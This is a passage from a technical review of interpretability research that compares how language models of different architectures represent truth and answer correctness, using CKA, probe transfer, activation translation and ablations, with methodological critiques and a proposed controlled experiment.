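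The study is good evidence that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters arrange different kinds of fact in similar ways, at least for the relations in CounterFact. To test whether the arrangement is related to truth, one could repeat the comparison with pairs of false sentences, such as two that give the same person different wrong mother tongues. If the tables still agreed just as closely, the agreement would come from the sentences' topics.

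### Similarity on questions that models get wrong

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested the correctness of models' own answers. Their main experiments used 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they added two models with 70 and 72 billion as a check on scale. Each model answered 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and TruthfulQA. They recorded activations at the last token of the problem, before the model began its answer.

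Usama and Chang found that models were more similar on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved. One might expect the reverse if networks become similar because they converge on reality. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap was higher on the harder problems too (0.645 against 0.584), as was CKA between the two largest models (0.901 against 0.839). Similarity was also higher for problems that both models in a pair got wrong (0.959) than for those both got right (0.897).

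The difference between hard and easy problems varied by subject. CKA was 0.084 higher for hard problems than for easy ones on TruthfulQA and 0.110 higher on the science questions, but almost the same on HellaSwag. In mathematics it was lower for hard problems, at 0.76 compared with 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work alike, but they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

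Hard and easy problems also differ in wording, length and subject. Ordinary CKA is sensitive to all of these, and with so few problems it is also high by chance, so the comparison does not isolate correctness. It does show that a high similarity score is not evidence that two models can answer correctly. In TruthfulQA, wrong answers are often popular misconceptions. High similarity there does not establish that the models share them, because the activations come from before the answer and may reflect only the question.

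The researchers also compared untrained networks. Over all 800 problems, these had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained networks had 0.612. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang conclude that the transformer design makes networks similar from the start and that training drives them apart. Another possibility is that untrained networks agree about crude features of the input, such as which words it contains, and that training adds many other features on which networks agree less. Either way, a raw CKA of 0.8 or 0.9 between trained networks is not evidence that they learned the same thing. (The paper does not explain why trained networks score 0.612 here but at least 0.830 on both the hard and the easy problems. The figures may average over different layers.)

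The comparison most relevant to shared truth comes from Usama and Chang, who divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between networks averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. So the networks were more similar where the probe could not yet predict correctness, the opposite of what a shared representation of correctness would produce. But the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in general, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

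### Do networks share and use information about correctness?

Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict one model's correctness from its activations and then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. It beat this baseline for 78 of 91 pairs of models. With stronger regularisation, its accuracy fell to 63%, no better than the baseline.

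The result is hard to interpret because the models' activations have different widths, and the paper describes no map or other way of matching them. Even if the transfer was sound, a probe could gain a few points by detecting which of the four benchmarks a question came from, since models do better on some benchmarks than on others.

To test whether models use this information about correctness, Usama and Chang deleted the directions that best predicted it from a model's own activations. On average, only 1.5% of answers changed. That test used only the five problems that every model had solved, so they repeated it on problems that at least ten models had solved. This time, 3% to 7% of answers changed, depending on the model, with an average of 5.5%. They conclude that networks share information about correctness but hardly use it.

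The deletion experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The network may hold the same information elsewhere, and answers are hardest to change on problems that most models solve. Predicting that an answer will be right is also different from computing it, so deleting a signal that a question is easy does not necessarily change the answer. And because the deleted directions came from each model separately, the experiment did not test a direction that the models share.

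### Translating one network's state into another's

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) intervened more directly. (This study is separate from Armstrong and colleagues' work on directions for correctness.) They paired each of five larger "teacher" models with each of four smaller "student" models, giving 20 pairs. For each pair, they used ridge regression to fit an affine map from the teacher's activations to the student's on the last token of a question. Like Usama and Chang, they recorded activations before any answer, so they did not fit the maps on true and false answers to the same question. A good fit shows that the networks represent questions in corresponding ways.

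How good the fit is depends on which layers are used. The table gives the average R² on questions left out of the fitting, with both activations taken three-quarters of the way through the network.

| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Affine, fitted to shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |
| Rotation only | −0.557 | −1.290 |
| Affine, fitted on the other dataset | −1.729 | −3.831 |

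The paper's main figure for TruthfulQA, about 0.50, is an average over all layer combinations. Choosing the best of 16 combinations for each pair gives 0.62 to 0.68.

Armstrong and colleagues infer from the third row that networks match up to an affine map but not up to a rotation. However, R² penalises rotations for something that does not affect a probe. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 in both networks and a correlation of ρ between them. Least squares shrinks its prediction towards the mean and gets R² = ρ². A rotation can't shrink anything and gets

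R² = 1 − (2 − 2ρ) = 2ρ − 1,

which is negative whenever ρ is below 0.5. At ρ = 0.4, the figures are 0.16 and −0.2, yet a probe reading that one feature would work equally well with either map, because AUC does not depend on scale. An unrelated rotation would score −1 in this simplified case, so −0.557 could reflect a real but imperfect match. The rotation also had no offset term, so any difference between the networks' average activations counted as error.

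An offset could also contribute to the collapse in the last row, which Armstrong and colleagues take as evidence that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy subspaces at right angles to each other. The questions in one dataset have a similar form, so their activations vary relatively little. If a map fitted on TruthfulQA misplaces the average of the arithmetic questions, the constant error can be several times larger than that variation, which makes R² strongly negative even if the map partly captures the differences between questions. Subtracting each dataset's average before testing would show how much of the collapse remains. The maps in this test were also fitted on only 200 questions, which is very few for activations with thousands of numbers.

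For the intervention, Armstrong and colleagues selected questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student did not. While the student processed the question, they blended the translated teacher activation into the student's own:

h_new = (1 − α) h_student + α ĥ_teacher,

where ĥ_teacher is the translated activation, rescaled to the length of the student's. For each pair they tried 16 combinations of layers and eight values of α, and reported the best of the 128 results. On TruthfulQA, this corrected between 14% and 50% of the selected answers, depending on the pair, with an average of 25.2%. On GSM8K the average was 25.5%.

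The rates are hard to attribute to the teacher's knowledge. They are maxima over 128 attempts on the same questions, and the paper reports no run with a random vector or with the teacher's activation for a different question. All the selected answers were wrong to begin with, so a disturbance could correct some by chance but could not turn a correct answer wrong. The arithmetic results add to this doubt, because the smallest α, 0.25, was best in 99.4% of configurations and the correction rate was zero whenever α was 0.8 or more. If the translated activation contained the teacher's solution, one would expect it to correct at least some answers when it largely replaced the student's activation.

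Fit quality (R²) was almost uncorrelated with the number of answers a pair corrected (r = −0.07), though with only 20 pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. A weak relationship would be unsurprising, because R² mostly reflects fit along the directions with the most variance, and these may not be the ones that affect the answer.

### Truth probes moved between networks

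The most direct evidence on truth comes from transferring a trained probe from one network to another. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, giving 30 ordered pairs. They subtracted each network's average activation, then fitted rotations between the networks' activations on 600 sentences without truth labels from SQuAD, a set of encyclopaedia passages and questions. They then trained difference-of-means probes on true and false TruthfulQA answers in one network and applied them in another.

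Over all 30 pairs, the moved probes had a median AUC of 0.806. In the 12 pairs studied first, the median was 0.824, compared with 0.873 for the receiving networks' own difference-of-means probes. The moved probes therefore kept 86% of the above-chance performance, within the 81 to 91% that Sadeghi and Becker found for affine maps. So a truth probe can work after a rotation moves it between families, even though Armstrong and colleagues obtained a negative R² with a rotation. Alpman and Altun calculate that a moved TruthfulQA probe does about as well as a new one trained on 21 labelled examples from the receiving network.

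Maps that fitted the neutral sentences more closely were worse at transferring probes. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression and several non-linear maps reached an R² of 0.58 to 0.66, while a rotation with the best overall scaling reached 0.41. Yet the rotation transferred probes better on average across TruthfulQA and three tests of other properties. Alpman and Altun trace this to directions in which the neutral text varies little. A quarter of the directions account for 97.3% of the variation in that text, but about a fifth of the TruthfulQA probe (measured by its squared weights) lies in the others. Ridge regression shrinks the weakest quarter of the directions seven times as much as the strongest, because errors there hardly affect the fit, whereas a rotation shrinks none of the directions it maps. This shrinking is the problem from the worked example on cycles, where a map could keep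 the topic and lose truth, and it helps to explain why R² was a poor guide to success.

The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of map. When Alpman and Altun read activations halfway through each network instead of 60% of the way, the median AUC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.806 to 0.709. Going through a third network had a smaller effect. Two rotations in a row, fitted on different sentences, typically kept about 96% of a direct rotation's above-chance performance, though the worst case kept only 63%.

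Alpman and Altun compared the direction of a moved probe with that of the receiving network's own probe. They corrected for sampling noise, much as Vicidomini did, and for directions that 600 sentences can't map. On TruthfulQA, the match after these corrections was 0.37, where 1 would mean identical directions. The networks share enough structure for one network's probe to work in another, but the rotation does not closely align their truth directions.

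Probes for behaviour transferred less reliably. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to match a user's stated opinion. For logistic regression probes, AUC fell from 0.82 on the receiving network's own activations to 0.62 after transfer. For difference-of-means probes, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This was partly because the models changed their answers on different questions. On prompts where the user argued against the model's answer, this mismatch accounted for nearly all of the difference-of-means probes' drop in AUC.

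Other studies have used probes to check text from several models without transferring the probes between networks. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's text detected invented names and facts in text from other models. The model each probe was trained for read that text, so the probe was never applied to another model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to check answers against documents, and states that nobody has tested whether such a probe transfers from one reading model to another. These studies show that false text is recognisable whoever wrote it, but not that different networks represent truth in the same way.

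*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on each attention head to detect whether an answer agreed with a given text or image, then compared the probes' accuracies head by head across networks. Between the language model Vicuna-7B and versions of it adapted to images, the accuracies had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, even when the test data differed. Between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which was trained separately, the correlation was 0.04 to 0.08. The adapted models inherit Vicuna's parameters almost unchanged, so their heads have similar roles to Vicuna's. But heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so head 5 of a layer in Vicuna need not correspond to head 5 of the same layer in Mistral. Two networks could therefore represent agreement with a text in the same way and still have a low correlation in this comparison.

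### What the evidence has in common

The studies find more agreement between networks about the truth of supplied text than about the correctness of their own answers. Part of the reason is that a statement such as "The Sun is a planet" is false for every network, but one network may answer a question correctly and another incorrectly. A correctness probe transferred to another network therefore has to work despite a change in which examples are correct. The small gain that Usama and Chang report for correctness probes is thus consistent with the much better results for TruthfulQA statements.

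There is also stronger evidence that a direction moved from one network to another can be used to read truth than that both networks use the direction in the same way. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, steering vectors lost more performance than probes when moved between networks in 11 of 12 cases. Alpman and Altun report that they studied only reading because their preliminary attempts to insert rotated activations into a running network failed criteria they had set in advance. Inserting activations can work for other content. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a rotation fitted on news sentences could carry factual concepts from an English model into separately trained models of five other languages. Those experiments changed what a sentence was about, such as which country it mentioned, and did not test whether the models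 represent truth in the same way.

Both groups that reported positive results for probes trained and tested them on TruthfulQA, so the probes may partly detect how its false answers are worded. Vicidomini used minimal pairs, which avoid much of this problem, but compared only angles and did not move an axis from one network to another.

Combining the two methods would give a clearer answer. One could fit a rotation on neutral text, use it to move a probe trained on statements about cities, and test the probe on minimal pairs about chemistry or animals. If the probe consistently ranked the true sentence above the false one, wording and topic would be unlikely to explain the result. Pairs of false sentences would serve as a control, because a probe for truth should not consistently rank one above the other.

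## Which architectural choices preserve the structure

Networks differ in where they normalise activations, how they arrange attention and feedforward blocks, and whether they use attention at all. These choices could affect how easily truth can be read from a network's activations from layer to layer, and how closely its truth structure matches another network's. A design can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

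### Attention, feedforward blocks and the truth axis

In all 14 models, Vicidomini separately recorded what attention (a) and the feedforward block (f) add to the activation h. At the layer where truth was easiest to read (the peak), attention's contribution separated true from false sentences better than the feedforward block's in every model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUCs were 0.845 for attention, 0.734 for the feedforward block and 0.792 for the whole residual stream. In four models, however, the difference in AUC between attention and the feedforward block was below 0.03, the smallest difference Vicidomini had decided to count.

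A contribution can contain information about truth and still work against the existing truth axis. To test for this, Vicidomini projected each contribution onto the axis and computed

d′ = (average for true sentences − average for false sentences) / standard deviation.

A positive d′ means a feedforward block's contribution pushes true and false sentences further apart along the axis, and a negative one means it pushes them together. The sign depends on where the axis is fitted. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, d′ went from +0.58 at the peak block to −0.82 one block later, but that axis came from activations that already included the peak block's feedforward contribution. When Vicidomini fitted the axis at other blocks, the switch in sign moved too, and still came one block after the fit. Fitting the axis just before the feedforward contribution was added turned the positive value negative.

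On this corrected axis, four Qwen and Llama models had feedforward values between −0.41 and −1.43 at the peak, and attention values between +1.26 and +1.63. The attention values still have the original flaw, because this axis is fitted to h + a and therefore includes attention's contribution. A fairer test measures later blocks against an axis from an earlier block, which can't include their contributions. In that test too, attention values were positive and feedforward values were negative almost everywhere. So attention tends to carry an existing truth axis forward, while feedforward blocks tend to write in the opposite direction.

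### Switching blocks off

Vicidomini then zeroed either the feedforward or the attention contributions in the three blocks after the peak and measured the AUC at the end of the third.

| Model | AUC on entry | AUC in a normal run | Change without feedforward | Change without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.712 | +0.103 | −0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.793 | +0.053 | −0.055 |
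| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | 0.551 | +0.193 | −0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.740 | +0.107 | −0.147 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.574 | +0.211 | −0.038 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.616 | 0.555 | +0.109 | −0.028 |
| Phi-2 | 0.694 | 0.655 | +0.056 | −0.025 |
| Granite-1b | 0.662 | 0.607 | +0.075 | −0.045 |
| Granite-3b | 0.682 | 0.570 | +0.131 | +0.011 |

Switching off the feedforward blocks raised the AUC in all nine models, by 0.053 to 0.211. (The paper's text gives the smallest gain as 0.019, for Qwen2.5-3B, but the AUCs it lists for that model differ by 0.053.) Switching off attention lowered the AUC in every model except Granite-3b, where the change was within sampling error.

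The table uses an axis refitted in each condition. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refitted axis reached 0.815 without the feedforward blocks, up from 0.712 in the normal run, while the original axis reached only 0.757. More than half of the gain therefore lay along a different direction and did not come from protecting the original axis.

Switching off a whole block also removes everything else it writes, such as information about the topic or the next word. For a narrower test, Vicidomini split each feedforward contribution into a part along the truth axis v and a remainder:

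f∥ = (f·v)v and f⊥ = f − f∥.

Only f∥ can immediately change a sentence's position on the axis. Removing it raised the AUC in 17 of 18 tests across six models, but the average change was just 0.014. Removing a random direction changed the AUC by at most 0.001. So the feedforward blocks do write against the axis, but the effect is small. Three changes of that size would add up to only about 0.04, while TinyLlama's AUC falls by 0.174 over the three blocks.

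Removing f⊥ instead, at the block just after the peak, lowered the later AUC by 0.021 to 0.033 in Qwen2.5-3B, OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama. In the other three models, it left the AUC unchanged or raised it slightly. Because f⊥ can't move a sentence along the axis by itself, later blocks in the first three models must have turned some of it into a truth signal. Feedforward blocks therefore weaken the current axis but also contribute to later ones.

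Most of these models have gated feedforward blocks, which multiply a list of values by a list of gates that control how much of each value passes through. Vicidomini replaced one list or the other with its average over the true and false sentences of a pair, so that it was the same for both. In seven models, averaging the values raised the AUC by 0.064 to 0.123, and averaging the gates raised it by 0.008 to 0.113. The values had the larger effect in six models, and the gates had a slightly larger effect in TinyLlama.

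### Normalisation, parallel blocks and experts

The Qwen, Llama, TinyLlama and Granite models normalise what each component reads from the residual stream. OLMo-2 instead normalises what each component writes to it, and Gemma-2 does both. (The one-layer network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied needed normalisation for a linear probe to work at all, but that doesn't settle where a large network should put it.)

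OLMo-2-1B had the weakest truth signal of the 14 models. Even a full linear probe reached an AUC of only 0.644. Lack of knowledge doesn't obviously explain this, since Granite-1b completed fewer facts correctly (26% against 33%) but its probe reached 0.806. OLMo-2-1B is also the only model that normalises outputs alone. That design could have weakened the signal, but with no other model like it to compare, its training could equally be responsible. Its blocks still had their usual roles in the switching-off experiment.

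Gemma-2 normalises outputs before adding them to the residual stream, so Vicidomini had to record contributions after normalisation. The AUC of attention's contribution at the peak was about 0.90 in both Gemma models, the highest of all. One block after the peak, the feedforward contribution had a d′ of −0.59 in the base model and −0.44 in the instruction-tuned one. Together with OLMo-2-1B's −0.51, these are the three weakest negative values among the models without experts. Normalising outputs may therefore weaken the feedforward blocks' opposition to the axis, though Qwen2.5-0.5B, which does not normalise outputs, has a similar value of −0.64. The experiment that switched off whole blocks did not include Gemma-2.

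Phi-2 has parallel blocks, so its feedforward block reads h instead of h + a. The opposition between attention and the feedforward block persisted, although Vicidomini predicted that it would disappear. With the axis fitted to h + a, attention's d′ was between +0.59 and +1.18, and the feedforward block's was between −0.64 and −0.71. The opposition therefore doesn't require attention to run before the feedforward block. On an axis that includes the feedforward block's own output, the block's value was near zero, compared with about +0.5 to +0.8 in most of the sequential models. Phi-2's feedforward blocks also have no gates, so this difference may not come from the parallel arrangement.

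The two Granite models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks. Vicidomini expected them to behave like the other models. Their attention layers did, with values of +1.12 and +1.14. The feedforward value was +0.47 in Granite-3b and −0.58 in Granite-1b. Vicidomini treats both as departures from the pattern, but −0.58 is within the range of the models without experts. Even in Granite-3b, the feedforward values were slightly negative two blocks earlier and two blocks later.

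The proposed explanation is that the router may send the two sentences of a pair to different experts, so their difference would mix the outputs of two functions. Counting the experts the two sentences share would test this, but Vicidomini has not yet done so. Despite the unusual sign, switching off Granite-3b's feedforward blocks after the peak raised the AUC by 0.131.

### Which designs agree with other networks

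The table below gives each model's average agreement with the other 13 in Vicidomini's comparison of the angles between truth axes, corrected for measurement error.

| Design | Models | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised inputs | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2, TinyLlama | 0.761 to 0.860 |
| Normalised outputs | OLMo-2-1B | 0.804 |
| Both normalised | Gemma-2-2b, base and tuned | 0.779 and 0.670 |
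| Parallel blocks | Phi-2 | 0.830 |
| Mixture of experts | Granite-1b and Granite-3b | 0.815 and 0.774 |

Only the tuned Gemma model falls outside the first row's range. Phi-2 ranks fourth, behind three closely related Qwen models, even though its layers are arranged differently from those of all the other models. None of these designs seems to prevent agreement, though the agreement may not be only about truth.

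Gemma-2 also shows why readability and agreement need separate tests. For any three relations, if the product of the three cosines between their axes is negative, changing which end of each axis is called "true" cannot make all three cosines positive. The product was negative for 5% of triples in the base Gemma model, 2% in the tuned one and 14 to 31% in the others. Gemma's axes for different kinds of fact are therefore the most consistent with one another, yet the tuned model agrees least with other networks.

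### Replacing attention

A larger change is to remove attention altogether. State-space models such as Mamba carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text so far instead of attending to individual earlier tokens. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares them with transformers, mainly Mamba-1.4B with Pythia-1.4B. These two models use the same tokeniser and were both trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so this is closer to a controlled comparison than most.

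In Pythia, a single direction accounts for a large share of the variation in activations, while in Mamba the variation is spread more evenly across directions. Attention seems to cause this concentration. In Jamba2, which mixes attention and Mamba layers, the top direction's share jumped after each attention layer and declined over the Mamba layers that followed.

This dominant direction does not contain an unusual amount of factual information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to identify the object of a factual sentence, such as the city in a sentence about a country's capital. The probes needed about the same number of dimensions in Pythia and Mamba to reach a given accuracy. Removing the largest directions of variation also reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both models.

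They then whitened each network's activations X by computing X Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of that network's activations on general text, and compared the networks using CKA. Whitening makes the activations vary equally in every direction, so a dominant direction no longer determines the score. In the earlier example of two networks that represent topic and truth at opposite strengths, whitening would raise CKA from 0.02 to 1.

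After whitening, Pythia and Mamba differed markedly on general text but were much more similar on sentences about a single relation. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, because ordinary CKA is higher by chance in small samples, particularly after whitening. The dataset has at most about 1,000 facts per relation, compared with 10,000 tokens of general text. But sample size can't explain a change over training, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that Pythia's similarity to Mamba reached its final level within the first 4% of Pythia's training. Nearest neighbours also matched well at corresponding depths.

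The results suggest that networks can organise facts similarly without attention. But the sentences came from Wikipedia and had no false counterparts, so the study does not show whether the two designs separate true from false in the same way.

### Shaping operators and corrective paths

Instead of comparing existing designs, one could build networks to be comparable. Nikooroo and Engel (2025), in *Cross-Model Semantics in Representation Learning*, propose layers of the form

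f(x) = S W x + φ(x),

where W is an ordinary learned matrix. S is a linear shaping operator that imposes a constraint, for example by projecting onto a chosen subspace. The corrective path φ is a learned non-linear function that restores flexibility the constraint removes.

This could plausibly help because two unconstrained networks can place the same feature along any direction. If both use the same S and it keeps only 50 of 500 directions, the constrained part of each network's output must lie in the same 50 dimensions. The networks could still rotate features within those dimensions, and φ could produce output outside them, so their directions for the same feature may still differ.

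Nikooroo and Engel trained small networks on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and an artificial task with known underlying factors. They compared a plain network, a convolutional network and one with projections and corrective paths. They defined three measures of alignment: CKA, the overlap between the networks' main subspaces, and the accuracy of a probe trained on one network and tested on another.

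Their results include none of these three measures. They report that the constrained network learned faster than the plain one and was slightly more accurate, though it had no major advantage on CIFAR-10. Replacing its projection with an ordinary layer lowered accuracy slightly. Both networks' results had a similar spread across twenty random starting points, and strong image noise harmed both about equally. These results don't test the abstract's claim that constraints make representations more stable across architectures, though it may be right, and none of the tasks involves language or truth.

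### Architectural family against training organisation

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared four language models using 12 pairs of related words and 12 pairs of synonyms. Three of the models, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, are decoder-only transformers, in which attention doesn't cover later tokens. For the fourth, FLAN-T5-base, the paper used activations from the encoder, where attention covers both earlier and later tokens.

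In the middle layers, CKA ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 between pairs of decoder-only models, but from 0.013 to 0.11 between a decoder-only model and FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, by this measure, architectural family predicts alignment better than the organisation that trained the model does. Nearest-neighbour overlap did not clearly support this, since the range among decoder-only models (0.19 to 0.43) mostly coincided with the range for comparisons with FLAN-T5 (0.10 to 0.40).

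The CKA figures are also unreliable. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, untrained copies scored 0.81 to 0.82 while the trained models scored 0.013 to 0.015. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activation values and relies mainly on nearest neighbours elsewhere in the study.

A more basic problem is that the four models come from four different organisations, so no pair can be used to estimate the effect of sharing a developer. FLAN-T5 also differs from the rest in its training task and data. One encoder was less similar to three decoders by CKA, and any of these differences could be the reason.

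Cárdenas Piepereit also trained networks to translate activations between models. For the three pairs of decoder-only models, the translated activation matched the correct one of 20 questions 45 to 50% of the time, while translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance (5%). Inserting translated activations while the receiving model generated text had a detectable effect only from Qwen2 to Phi-3, where the output was closest to the source question in 23.3% of 30 trials, compared with none in the control. Both attempts with Mistral as the receiver failed. All three models in the insertion test are decoder-only, so sharing that broad architecture was not enough for activations to transfer.

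### Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two variants of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. Both variants were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the model's existing ones. Linear probes distinguished the two variants' activations with an AUC of 1.000 within the first three layers in four models and 0.9997 at layer 23 in Pythia-1.4B. Before fine-tuning, the best probes had reached only about 0.72 to 0.84.

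The models differed greatly in effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions along which their activations vary.

| Model | Lowest effective rank in any layer | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.06 | 388.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 270.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.6 | 260.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.5 | 187.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.9 | 234.4 |

Gemma-2's pooled activations had a high rank in every layer, while the rank for Llama and Qwen fell to nearly one in some layers. Zolfaghari takes this as evidence that the geometry of the honest–dishonest distinction depends partly on architecture. But these ranks reflect all the variation in the activations, including variation from topic and length, not just the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

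The low ranks could come from the way Zolfaghari averaged activations over the tokens of each text. Cárdenas Piepereit found that such averages made almost any two words look identical in decoder-only models, because one early token had a huge activation whatever the text said. Suppose that token has a value of 1,000 along one direction and all other tokens have values near zero. The average is about 100 for a ten-token text and about 50 for a twenty-token text. Text length would then account for most of the variation and bring the effective rank close to one. The rank in Qwen2.5-7B falls from 270 at layer 3 to 1.06 at layer 5, which would fit such a value appearing suddenly, though Zolfaghari did not test this explanation.

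The near-perfect probes may also be detecting traces of fine-tuning rather than honesty. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further variants of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a detectable trace whatever the data contain. The direction separating these control variants had an average cosine below 0.05 with the honesty direction, which Zolfaghari takes to suggest that the two signals are largely distinct. But each fine-tuning run may leave a different trace, so the low cosine doesn't rule out that the honesty probes are detecting one too.

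The training settings also varied. The LoRA matrices had rank 32 for Llama, 24 for Qwen and Gemma-2-9B, and 16 for the two smallest models, which were also trained on fewer examples. Fine-tuning changed the feedforward blocks only in Qwen. These differences make it harder to attribute the contrast to architecture, although Llama and Gemma-2-9B had fairly similar settings and still differed sharply in effective rank.

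When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the probes' AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which suggests that the direction depended on the original wording and did not represent correctness in general. Oddly, the fingerprint did not persist through the rewording either. Zolfaghari notes that the variants in this test may have had different LoRA settings because the original computing environment was lost, so their fingerprint may also have differed from the one the probes were trained on. Steering along the direction was inconclusive about causation, because settings strong enough to have an effect often made the models produce repetitive nonsense.

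### Separating architecture from data

We can't tell from released models which of their differences come from architecture, because developers change many things at once. Gemma-2 differs from Llama in normalisation, but also in training text, tokeniser and teacher model. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* suggests a shared tokeniser as a likely reason why the final layers of two Llama models were so similar. In Vicidomini's set, every model that normalises both inputs and outputs comes from Google, and the only one with parallel blocks comes from Microsoft. Adding more Gemma models would show more precisely how Gemma differs from the rest, but wouldn't explain why.

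TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-1B share a basic architecture, but their average agreement with other networks differs by 0.056. This is the same as the gap between Phi-2, which uses parallel blocks, and Granite-3b, which uses a mixture of experts. Fixing the feedforward gates raised the AUC by 0.113 in TinyLlama but by only 0.028 in Llama. Differences of this size between two designs could therefore come entirely from training.

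A controlled experiment would train networks from scratch and change one architectural choice at a time. For example, it could train five designs (normalised inputs, normalised outputs, both, parallel blocks and a mixture of experts) on each of two text collections, with three random starting points per combination, for a total of 30 networks. All would have the same tokeniser, similar sizes and the same amount of text, and each design would need its own tuned learning rate for a fair comparison. Adding invented facts to both collections would ensure that every network had seen the facts in the test.

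Three kinds of comparison would then separate the causes.

| Networks being compared | What can make them differ |
|---|---|
| Same design, same text | random starting point |
| Different design, same text | starting point and architecture |
| Same design, different text | starting point and data |

If average agreement were 0.90 in the first row, 0.88 in the second and 0.75 in the third, architecture would account for a drop of 0.02 and data for a drop of 0.15. The first row is needed as a baseline because networks trained from different starting points never match perfectly.

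To make this a test of truth, researchers could measure agreement by moving truth probes between the networks and testing them on minimal pairs, with pairs of false sentences as a control. They could also use the same networks to find which designs keep truth readable, by measuring AUC at every layer and repeating Vicidomini's switching-off experiments. Comparing networks at equal text-prediction accuracy would help, since a design that only learns faster might otherwise appear to preserve truth better.
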